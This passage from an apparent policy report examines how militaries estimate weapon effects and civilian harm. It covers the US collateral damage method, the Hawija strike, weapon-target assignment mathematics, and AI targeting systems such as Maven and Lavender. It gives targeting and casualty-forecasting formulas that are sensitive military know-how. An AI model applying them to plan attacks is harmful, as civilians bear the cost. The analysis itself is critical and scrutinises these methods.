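Coupland tried to use medical effects to decide which weapons the law should forbid. The law of war bans weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and he wanted an objective test for that phrase. He proposed nine criteria, based on military statistics and data on 17,068 patients from ICRC hospitals. For example, a weapon would fail if it killed more than 25% of its casualties in the field, or if more than 7% died in a hospital with basic facilities. In 1997 the ICRC's SIrUS project, named after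 the legal phrase, published a report with the same aim, which Coupland edited.

The most obvious objection is that the legal test is whether suffering is unnecessary for a military purpose, and hospital records contain no information about that purpose. Coupland expected this objection and acknowledged that defenders of antipersonnel mines would argue that the mines were useful. The data were also incomplete because ICRC hospitals could not count people who died on the way, and he thought fewer than 10% of the casualties in those wars reached these hospitals.

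Coupland's later work with Meddings also suggests that the test could forbid or allow the same rifle depending on whom its users had been shooting at, because an ordinary rifle is already close to the 25% line in battle and would be far over it in a massacre. Coupland tried to keep some of the context constant by specifying the level of hospital care and using only patients who arrived within 24 hours when he compared death rates. With these controls, medical data can show that one weapon does more harm than another in similar conditions, as his figures for mines did. The data are much less suited to setting a fixed limit for weapons used in all sorts of wars.

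Diplomats have had the same argument about autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva, where a group of government experts has been meeting to discuss "lethal autonomous weapon systems". Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It*, written for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, that countries including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel wanted to keep the word "lethal" because it was in the group's mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Switzerland and many others thought it unnecessary. They argued that the law of war does not classify weapons by lethality, that autonomous weapons can also injure people and destroy objects, and that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a characteristic. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots made the last argument in almost the same words in *Box I* (2025).

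The chair first tried to define "lethal" as able to kill a person, but states could not agree on the definition, and his team removed it. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair explained the removal to observers in January 2026. The resulting draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), keeps the word without defining it. It adds that a system still counts if someone can use it without loss of life, for instance to damage objects.

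The compromise left room for different readings, and the argument resumed at the group's last session. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), South Korea proposed adding a reference to lethal force. Panama and Ireland objected, and New Zealand thought any such addition would need to make clear that "lethal" referred to what a weapon was capable of. On the final day, the same transcript shows, the chair stated for the record that the description depended on a system's capabilities, not on what it was designed to do. The group adopted its report by consensus, and in November states agreed to work on an instrument for two more years, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

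Capability is a sensible basis for deciding which weapons rules should cover, because a government can assess it before anyone uses the weapon. But almost any weapon, including a rubber bullet, can kill someone in some circumstances. A commander therefore can't infer how likely a system is to kill anyone in a particular attack from the fact that it is "lethal" in this sense.

### Reusing an estimate in another setting

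A success rate from tests or past combat is an average over the conditions in which people collected the data. Suppose a weapon disables a vehicle 80% of the time in open country and 30% of the time among buildings. If 90% of the recorded attacks took place in open country, the overall success rate is 75%. A force that then uses the same weapon in a war where 80% of the attacks are among buildings will succeed only 40% of the time, even though every recorded result was correct.

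An analyst can correct for this by keeping the two rates separate and weighting them for the new war. That works only if somebody recorded where each attack took place. It also fails if the data don't cover the new setting, such as deep snow.

Governments were strongly tempted to apply results from Desert Storm to other wars. The Pentagon's Bottom-Up Review of 1993 cited the effectiveness of advanced weapons in that war to support its recommendations on what to buy. GAO cautioned that the war's lessons were limited because its conditions had been unique. A success rate from a short desert campaign may still be the best figure available for a war in a cloudy, wooded country, but anyone who uses it should expect a wider range of results.

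People and programs are likely to make different mistakes when they reuse an estimate. A weaponeer who knows the 75% figure and sees that the target is in a city may distrust the figure without being able to say exactly how wrong it is. A program can account for the buildings only if its designers included them as an input and somebody enters them correctly. But people often pass on a number and forget the conditions attached to it. Designers can make a program store those conditions with the number and block any calculation outside them, although this protects only against differences they thought to include.

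A program can also give the same unsuitable figure to every staff that uses it, so one error affects many attacks. The staffs can find such an error fairly quickly if they pool their results. If a predicted success rate of 75% were correct, the chance of four or fewer successes in ten attacks would be only about 2%, so that result would be good reason to doubt the figure. A staff that had seen only one or two of those attacks would probably attribute the failures to bad luck.

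## How harm to civilians is estimated

The collateral damage estimate is a prediction of the harm a weapon would do to civilians near its target. Commanders use it to judge whether the attack would be lawful and to find out who has to approve it.

### The proportionality rule

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) forbids any attack expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Gillard (2018), in a legal study for the think tank Chatham House, calls the rule's essence uncontroversial. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but its instructions to targeting staffs repeat the rule in nearly the same words.

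Under Article 57, the people who plan and carry out attacks must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also refrain from disproportionate attacks, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would be disproportionate. The ICRC points out that civilian harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm. An attack that would kill one civilian for a large military gain may therefore be unlawful if the attacker could have avoided that death by waiting an hour.

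The rule concerns expected harm, so the actual death toll doesn't settle whether an attack was lawful. An attack may be lawful even though it kills fifty civilians nobody could have known were there. If planners expected an attack to kill fifty civilians for a trivial gain, it is unlawful even if all of them happened to be away.

A collateral damage estimate covers only the expected civilian harm, which a commander still has to weigh against the military advantage of the strike. If an analyst forecasts five civilian deaths, most people would call that excessive when the target is a parked supply truck, and many would accept it when the target is a missile launcher about to fire on a city. There is no agreed rate for converting military advantage into civilian lives.

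Lawyers disagree even about how strict a standard the word "excessive" sets. At a 2007 course for US Army lawyers, Wright asked a panel whether there was any consensus on its meaning. The panel included an Israeli military planner, an ICRC legal adviser and an American legal commentator. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was merely unreasonable.

### The five levels of the American method

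The fullest public account of the American method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A Joint Chiefs of Staff training syllabus (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, so some details may have changed.

The method relies on a distance called the collateral effects radius, beyond which the risk to civilians falls below a set threshold. The analyst checks whether any homes, schools or other civilian objects lie within this distance of the target. If none do, the attack gets a "low" rating and the analysis normally stops. Otherwise it gets a "high" rating and the analyst goes on to the next level.

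| Level | Name | What the analyst adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial analysis | Confirms the target's identity and legal status, then searches an area large enough for almost any non-nuclear American weapon |
| 2 | General analysis | Uses a radius for guided weapons as a class |
| 3 | Weaponeering analysis | Uses a radius for a particular weapon and way of delivering it |
| 4 | Refined analysis | Considers how strong the nearby buildings are, and restricts how the weapon may explode |
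| 5 | Casualty analysis | Forecasts the number of civilian casualties |

The area usually shrinks at each level because the analyst assumes more about the attack. An attack rated high at the first level may be rated low at the third, but the low rating holds only if the force uses the weapon the analyst assumed or one with a smaller radius. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that these restrictions can make the attack more likely to fail or put friendly forces in more danger.

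People can still be hurt when the rating is low. In the first three levels, the threshold is a 10% chance that a person standing unprotected in the open will suffer a serious wound. If 20 people are standing just outside the area, each with an independent 8% chance of such a wound, the chance that at least one of them suffers one is about 81%. The real risk will often be smaller, because the radii allow for inaccuracy and the tables round them up. At the fourth level, the threshold concerns blast damage to buildings, because the method assumes that civilians nearby are mostly indoors.

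The analyst forecasts a number of casualties only at the fifth level. This level is also compulsory for some attacks, including any on a "dual-use" target, one that serves both military and civilian purposes. For each building or open space in the area, the formula is:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The analyst takes the number of people from a table of typical occupancy for each kind of place by day, by night and during special events such as religious holidays. If the staff has better information about a particular building, the analyst uses that instead. The casualty factor is the share of those people who count as casualties, and is either 1 or 0.25.

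Suppose 2,000 square feet of an office building lie inside the area and the casualty factor is 0.25. If the table gives 12 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 2 by night, the forecast is 6 casualties by day and 1 by night. If families who have fled the fighting are sleeping in the offices, raising the true night figure to 20 people per 1,000 square feet, the night forecast should be 10. The analyst calculated correctly but used a table figure that applies to an ordinary night.

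### How a casualty threshold moves the decision

The 2015 method compares the forecast with the non-combatant and civilian casualty cutoff value, which the Secretary of Defense or the President normally sets for a particular operation. If the forecast is at or below the cutoff, the attack gets a low rating even if the analyst expects casualties. With a cutoff of 3, the invented attack on the target near the offices would get a low rating as long as it happened at night. If both the day and night figures exceeded the cutoff, the rating would be high, and the decision would go to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated it.

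The cutoff therefore determines who decides on an attack. It can't determine whether the attack is proportionate, because that also depends on what the attack would achieve. An attack on either side of the cutoff may be lawful or unlawful.

According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon removed the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018. That year's targeting manual still requires referral to senior officials when expected harm exceeds a threshold, but the cutoff value is no longer a standard way of setting that threshold.

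### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list many of the method's gaps in their own instruction. The method allows for a weapon's usual inaccuracy but assumes that the weapon works. It omits passers-by, on foot or in vehicles, whose presence nobody could reasonably predict. It also omits secondary explosions, which occur when an attack sets off fuel or munitions stored at the target, because analysts cannot consistently measure or predict them. The instruction advises commanders to remain aware of that extra risk but gives no figure for it.

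Staffs also do not have to use the method for tank guns, or for most of the guns and rockets that aircraft fire directly at a target. The tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and the dangerous distance can be much greater on flat, open ground. Debris thrown by a blast has been a significant hazard to civilians in operations, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that its effects have not been characterised.

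The estimate also leaves out people who arrive after the analyst has finished, unless somebody updates it. The instruction calls estimates "perishable" for this reason. Its 2009 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, required commands to use images of the target area no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Under the 2015 edition, an analyst without images from the past 90 days had to present the additional risk to the commander.

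A city at war can change a lot even in 90 days. When there is no time for a full estimate, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a quick one, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a degraded version with more risk.

The most serious gap is probably misidentification, because the method's detailed estimates of harm assume that the attack is on the right target. The analyst checks that somebody has positively identified the target but does not repeat the identification. A footnote in the 2015 instruction reports that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

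Video surveillance can miss civilians who stay indoors. In September 2015, a Dutch airstrike in the Iraqi city of Mosul hit a family home that the coalition fighting Islamic State had mistaken for one of the group's headquarters (Treffers 2020, *Airwars learns that another Coalition ally had refused to conduct deadly Hawijah*). Analysts had 95 minutes of video, recorded over three days, in which they saw no women or children and saw someone open the gate for cars. Basim Razzo, who lost his wife, daughter, brother and nephew in the attack, later explained that the women had stayed indoors because of the heat and because Islamic State forced them to cover themselves.

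The method counts people inside the target as civilians only if the analyst knows that civilians are there or that the building has a civilian use. If a family lives in a building that the analyst believes is only a headquarters, the forecast would therefore leave them out, even if the analyst counted the neighbours carefully.

### The Hawija strike

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija. The bombs set off explosives stored there. The second explosion destroyed the surrounding industrial area and wrecked homes beyond it, and at least 70 civilians died.

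The planners knew that the building might contain explosives. US Central Command's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, an American military inquiry, states that earlier reports had identified the site as a bomb factory and a weapons cache. Treffers quotes a 2016 Dutch defence ministry investigation, according to which the planners had also studied earlier attacks on similar targets and concluded that the damage could exceed the official estimate. But they expected the damage to stay within the industrial complex, which they thought would be empty of civilians at night, so they moved the attack to midnight. The Dutch officer with the power to veto the attack judged that the expected damage was not excessive.

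The 2015 edition of the American method appeared six months after the strike, so an earlier edition was in force at the time. The planners used their own judgment to assess secondary explosions separately, and they were wrong. Their separate assessment suggests that the earlier edition, like the 2015 one, left out secondary explosions.

After the strike, the coalition calculated that the factory had probably held more than 18,060 kilograms of explosives, which would have made it the largest bomb factory Islamic State had ever had. Earlier attacks on smaller factories were a poor guide to the effects of this one. The explosion damaged more than 400 buildings. An unnamed senior officer told the monitoring group Airwars that at least one other coalition member had already refused to carry out the attack.

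A forecast can also easily omit a rare but very large explosion. Suppose the planners had thought there was a 10% chance that an explosion would reach the houses and kill 70 people. The average would be 7 deaths, but a planner who used the most probable outcome would have written down zero.

The death toll is still uncertain. *Ten years after Hawija*, a timeline by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, records that within two weeks US Central Command had told the Dutch defence minister it was "credible" that the strike had caused up to 74 deaths. PAX's own research found at least 85, according to its *Dutch Minister of Defense travels to Hawija to apologise*. Treffers reports that the ICRC is said to have put the number as high as 170 at the time. Some of those who died had fled to Hawija from other parts of Iraq, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of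 Hawija* (2025), and a table of typical occupancy would not include them.

A Dutch commission of inquiry led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025 after more than four years of work. It found that the Netherlands had taken calculated risks and relied heavily on limited American intelligence, according to NL Times' *Dutch airstrike in Hawija took deliberate risks, resulting in civilian deaths*. The Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target and could not check what the Americans gave them. The officer who held the veto also had no Dutch military lawyer to advise him, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike and Lays Out Further* (2025). The veto was meant to be a separate national check on the attack, but the officer relied on the same information as the people he was checking.

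The commission also criticised what happened afterwards. The pilots saw the explosion and suspected civilian casualties. The next morning, the commander of the Dutch detachment had to state on a form whether he suspected civilian harm. He ticked "no" because he had not seen hard evidence. The minister, Jeanine Hennis, later gave parliament incomplete and incorrect information, and the Dutch public learned of their country's role only in 2019, from journalists.

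In March 2025, two months after the report, the defence ministry announced that a military base had found a video of the aftermath that the military had claimed was overwritten. It showed the industrial area "completely wiped out" and the homes around it heavily damaged. The commission responded that it would revise its conclusions and called for the people involved to testify under oath.

The Dutch defence minister travelled to Iraq in January 2026 and apologised for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence", as Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026) reports. NL Times (2026) adds that his ministry still considers the strike legally justified. Both positions can be right, since the strike's legality depends on what the attackers expected. But inaccurate intelligence is only part of the explanation. It understated how much explosive was in the factory,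 but the planners themselves believed that the damage would stop at the edge of the industrial area.

### Comparing forecasts with results

A single strike can't show how reliable the method is. As with success rates, a proper test would have to compare forecasts with independent counts of the harm across many attacks, including those that seemed to go well.

The main difficulty is counting casualties. If commanders report civilian harm only when they have hard evidence, as happened after Hawija, many casualties go unrecorded and the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

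Some of the best-known evidence on the wider pattern of harm comes from the 2017 battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa, where American aircraft supported Kurdish-led forces against Islamic State. RAND, an American research organisation, spent months studying why so many civilians suffered. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that the main causes were poor intelligence and conditions on the ground, and quotes RAND as finding that the Pentagon had followed its own policies and procedures.

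*Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’ as Pentagon Promises* (2022) reports that the coalition put the number of civilians killed in Raqqa at 178, much lower than another estimate in RAND's review. The fighting left an estimated 60% to 80% of the city uninhabitable. KTVZ, an American broadcaster, gives RAND's ratio of about three damaged structures for each civilian casualty. These are totals for a whole battle, so they don't show how far any single estimate was off. They do show a problem that accurate estimates for single strikes would not solve, because RAND found that commanders had concentrated on the risk of casualties in each strike and largely ignored the long-term effect on people's livelihoods.

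Small risks also add up across a campaign. Suppose 1,000 attacks are all rated low before the fifth level, and each has a 5% chance of killing one civilian. About 50 civilians will die, although no analyst forecast any casualties. Nobody was responsible for the total, even though each rating may have been correct under the method's rules.

In 2021, The New York Times reviewed the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found repeated failures of intelligence and identification. These assessments are good evidence of how attacks go wrong, but they can't show how often estimates are right because they exist only when someone has reported harm.

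### Whether formal estimates protect civilians

Supporters of formal estimates argue that preparing them makes staffs think about civilians early enough to change the plan. The third of the method's five basic questions is whether a different weapon or method would reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission. An analyst who has to answer it in writing may find an option that a hurried planner would miss, such as attacking an office when it is empty. In Defense Daily, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch makes a related case for the casualty cutoff, calling it a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about what level of civilian casualties is acceptable. She argues that this conversation may not happen without a number.

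This argument is plausible, but the effect of estimates is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same war fought without them. At Hawija, the planners moved the attack to midnight to protect civilians, which would probably have helped if the damage had stayed where they expected.

Critics answer that the numbers look more exact than they are. A forecast of six casualties may come from a table of typical occupancy and a casualty factor with only two possible values. The Joint Chiefs of Staff share this worry and tell staffs never to present the result as a precise "casualty count". CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' doctrine centre, likewise describes the estimate as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". A commander may still forget the warning when a screen shows a 6.

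Planners may also come to treat the cutoff as an allowance. If the cutoff is 10 and the forecast is 9, the staff needs no higher approval, and a busy planner may see little reason to look for an option that would reduce the forecast to 4. Article 57 still requires the planner to look, but the cutoff doesn't enforce that duty. When a forecast is near the cutoff, the analyst's choices can also affect whether the attack needs higher approval. The 2015 method lets analysts base the fourth level on either the nearest building or the weakest one. Using the weakest can produce a higher forecast, so an analyst under pressure to approve an attack has a reason to use the nearest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore require analysts to be consistent and to tell the commander what they assumed.

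Abolishing the cutoff would not remove these pressures. Commanders would still have a forecast and have to decide how much harm to accept, but with less guidance and perhaps less of a record. The better remedy for false precision is probably to give a range, list what the forecast leaves out, and check forecasts against results. One view quoted by Defense Daily is that such checks could benefit both sides of the argument, because correcting an overestimate of casualties would give commanders more freedom and correcting an underestimate would protect civilians. The Pentagon says that the process is rigorous and that it already updates the method with data from strikes.

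### American offices for reducing civilian harm

That checking requires staff. In an essay reposted as Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently's *Civilian Casualties*, Michael McNerney, a RAND researcher who worked on the Raqqa study, wrote that the Pentagon had "exactly zero permanent staff" whose sole priority was to prepare the military to reduce civilian harm, although he thought many people considered the work important. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan that included a permanent centre for civilian protection, and Congress wrote the centre into law that December.

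By spring 2025, according to Just Security, a new administration was seeking to roll back American commitments and systems for reducing civilian harm. Just Security advised European allies to consider the risk of continuing to rely on American intelligence for this purpose. The Netherlands promised that, before joining future coalitions, it would seek agreements with its regular military partners on reporting civilian casualties.

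The United States was still training people to make the estimates in 2026. The August syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff describes a five-day course in Virginia Beach that qualifies graduates as collateral damage analysts, with 18.5 hours of lectures and 12 hours of practical exercises. The course teaches them to forecast harm before an attack. Checking the forecast afterwards requires other people with access to the site or at least to witnesses, and McNerney had found that those posts were missing.

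## Software that recommends weapons for targets

The estimates described so far deal with one target at a time. A staff with several targets and too few weapons must also decide which weapon to use on which target, and computers can compare far more combinations than people can. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s. Early systems used elaborate, hand-built decision trees, while newer ones often learn patterns from data.

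### The weapon-target assignment problem

Operations researchers, who study how to use limited resources well, call this choice the weapon-target assignment problem. The simplest version has three inputs: the value V of each target, the probability p that one weapon destroys it, and the number of weapons available. For a defender, the targets are incoming threats such as missiles, and V is the loss if one gets through.

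The software chooses x, the number of weapons to assign to each target. If the attempts are independent, a target survives all of them with probability (1 − p)^x, as in the earlier formula for repeated attempts. The software looks for the assignment that makes this total as small as possible:

expected loss = sum of V(1 − p)^x over all targets

Suppose a defender has two interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of stopping a threat, and two threats are approaching. The first would cause a loss of 10 and the second a loss of 6. Firing one interceptor at each threat gives an expected loss of 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.2, or 3.2. Firing both at the first gives 10 × 0.04 + 6, or 6.4, because nothing stops the second. The defender should therefore fire one at each.

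If the values are 30 and 1 instead, assigning one interceptor to each threat gives an expected loss of 6.2, and assigning both to the first gives 2.2, so the defender should let the second threat through.

| Assignment | Expected loss with values 10 and 6 | Expected loss with values 30 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One interceptor on each threat | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Both on the first threat | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Both on the second threat | 10.24 | 30.04 |

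The interceptors are equally effective in both columns, so the best assignment changes only because someone assigned the threats different values. With these interceptors, it switches when the first threat is worth more than five times the second. An officer who set the ratio at 4 would get the opposite recommendation from one who set it at 6.

Someone has to assign the values, because no calculation can supply them. If the first threat is heading for a hospital and the second for a fuel depot, whoever sets the relative value of the two sites largely decides what the interceptors will do.

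Somebody also has to choose the objective. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) lists several that researchers have used, including destroying as many targets as possible, protecting particular assets and saving money. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of firing as a second objective, which usually means there is no single best answer. With values of 10 and 6, using no interceptors gives an expected loss of 16, using one gives 8 and using two gives 3.2. The software can list these options, but a person has to choose among them. A defender who expects a second wave, for example, might reasonably keep one interceptor back.

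The basic formula has no term for harm to bystanders. Designers can add one as a penalty, but they must then choose an exchange rate between civilian lives and military value. They can also block any weapon-target pairing whose forecast harm exceeds a limit. A limit avoids the exchange rate, but the formula then scores a pairing just below the limit as if it would harm nobody.

### Why large cases need approximation

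With two different interceptors and two threats, there are four ways to use both interceptors. With 20 of each, there are 20^20 ways, or about 10^26, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than three billion years to try them all.

A simple shortcut is to assign one interceptor at a time, always where it reduces the expected loss most. This gives the best answer if the interceptors are identical, but the result can be far from the best if they differ. Suppose interceptor A stops the first threat with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8, while B stops the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1. Both threats have a value of 10. The shortcut puts A on the first threat, after which B can reduce the expected loss by at most 1, leaving it at 10. Putting A on the second threat and B on the first would have reduced it to 4.

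*How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) credits Lloyd and Witsenhausen with showing that the problem of assigning weapons to targets is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Designers therefore often use heuristics, quick procedures that usually find a good assignment but may miss the best one.

Larger problems can now be solved without approximation. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reports finding the best answer for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and nearly the best for 200 of each within a few seconds. *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) presents a faster exact method. These results are for the static problem, in which nothing changes while the computer works. In a real battle, values and probabilities change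 from one round to the next, and each choice affects what is left for later.

An exact solution can also be wrong if its inputs are wrong. With threats worth 10 and 4, the best plan is one interceptor on each if p is 0.8, but both on the first if p is 0.5. A staff that believes p is 0.8 when it is really 0.5 will split its interceptors when it should assign both to the first threat. Even the number of weapons may be uncertain. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in September 2026 that the war with Iran had shown a need for better information about its own munitions stocks, as ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports.

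### What the Maven Smart System does

Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled targeting system. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

One of the fullest public descriptions is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven first combines intelligence from many sources on one map, and US Central Command's version used 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision programs then search images and video for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are supposed to check these labels. Tom's Hardware's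 *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* adds that blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

When a user selects a target, another program proposes and ranks ways to attack it. Tom's Hardware calls this program the AI Asset Tasking Recommender and reports that it suggests the platform, such as an aircraft, and the munition. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result, all on the same system. An Army description quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) includes a confirmation step before the strike, after which target information can pass to the artillery's software to generate fire missions.

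Maven also includes language models, which let users ask questions about the data in plain English and request possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has provided this function, but a dispute between the company and the Pentagon has put Claude's continued use in doubt.

Neither CSIS nor Tom's Hardware explains how the recommender scores its options. It may solve an assignment problem across many targets or just rank the available aircraft for one target at a time. In the second case, it could recommend the same aircraft for two targets, and a person would have to resolve the conflict.

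### Claims and evidence about Maven

Most of the figures for Maven's performance come from people who built it, bought it or run it. Palantir claims that the number of Maven users doubled every six months for more than two years. It also says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

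The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, a deputy undersecretary of defense said at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same event, the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that officials credit Maven with identifying more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours.

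Frank Whitworth, who led the intelligence agency that ran part of the programme, put its capacity at 1,000 an hour. Tom's Hardware reports this as 1,000 recommendations, and Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports it as 1,000 decisions, including decisions to dismiss a target. The difference matters for working out what people still do. If the figure means recommendations, the system would produce 24,000 in a full day, about seventy times the average number of targets struck. Finding candidates would then no longer limit the pace of an air campaign.

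Another widely repeated claim is that about 20 people with Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS traces the claim to an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024. An exercise can show how fast a staff produces targets, but it shows much less about how often the staff would be wrong in a war, because the organisers already know which targets are real.

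The Pentagon also insists that people stay in charge. In a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, an official said that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". According to the same report, the revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

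Independent evidence is much scarcer. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed against Iran, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts where the weather changes the landscape, but doesn't describe the test that produced this figure. It also reports that snow, foliage and decoys hinder Maven.

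The military may not have a record of which attacks used Maven, and without one, nobody can compare their error rates with those of other attacks. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had been used in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed the civilian was one of those the chief technology officer had described.

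Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, tried to avoid this problem by studying Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017. He found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, and according to the article's headline, harm increased. His findings count against any claim that the software had already made attacks safer for civilians. They are weaker evidence that it caused the increase, because the military still keeps secret which strikes used it and other things may have changed at the same time.

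Shabibi also describes an attack in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said he and the two friends killed beside him were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly found a vehicle and the error was in the judgment about who was inside.

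Maven could also prevent errors. According to the Bloomberg report, some targeting experts hope that software will check a proposed target against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. A program could run that check on every target, including those a tired analyst would have approved without checking.

The output figures don't measure whether the attacks achieved anything. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". It reports that Iran was still striking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began.

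Maven is spreading anyway. A Pentagon memo of 9 March 2026 ordered that it become a programme of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. Eight days before that deadline, Harper still described the change as an instruction. In October, a new licence gave every Marine Corps command access to Maven. Adamowski (2026) reported in November that Poland had signed a contract for it, in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

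### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used two other systems in Gaza, the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel's targets are mainly buildings. Airwars describes it as producing potential targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 people as potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas.

An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

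Most of the public detail about Lavender comes from six unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call for an investigation published in April 2024. They said the army approved in advance, early in the war, the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas member, and in some cases more than 100 for a senior commander. They also said the army preferred unguided bombs for junior members because it did not want to use expensive precision weapons on them.

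The Israeli military denied much of this, saying it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently, and officers assess the expected civilian harm and choose the munition for each strike.

The two accounts contradict each other on some points, but much of the disagreement is about how officers reviewed names in practice. An army could require an independent examination of every name while officers under pressure spent 20 seconds on each. Records of how long reviewers spent, and how often they rejected a name, would resolve much of this. Without them, outsiders have to weigh anonymous witnesses, who can't easily be questioned, against an institution with an interest in denying the claims.

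The American cutoff value determined who had to approve an attack, whereas the casualty limits the officers described, if they existed, determined how much harm was acceptable for a target of a given rank. Rank is a rough guide to military advantage, but the advantage of killing a particular junior fighter on a particular night may be close to nothing. A limit of 15 would still allow the attack if the forecast was 14. Somebody would have made the proportionality judgment once, for thousands of attacks, before anyone knew their circumstances.

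### Which judgments the software affects

The table shows how these systems affect each of the six judgments introduced at the start. "Shapes" means the software influences a judgment that a person formally makes. "Leaves alone" means people make the judgment without the software, often before it runs.

| Judgment | Assignment software | Maven | Gospel | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the target is | Leaves alone | Shapes | Shapes | Shapes, or in effect makes |
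| What effect is wanted | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| What the weapon will do | Leaves alone | Probably shapes | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| What harm civilians will suffer | Leaves alone | Shapes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Whether that harm is acceptable | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Whether to attack | Shapes | Shapes | Shapes | Shapes |

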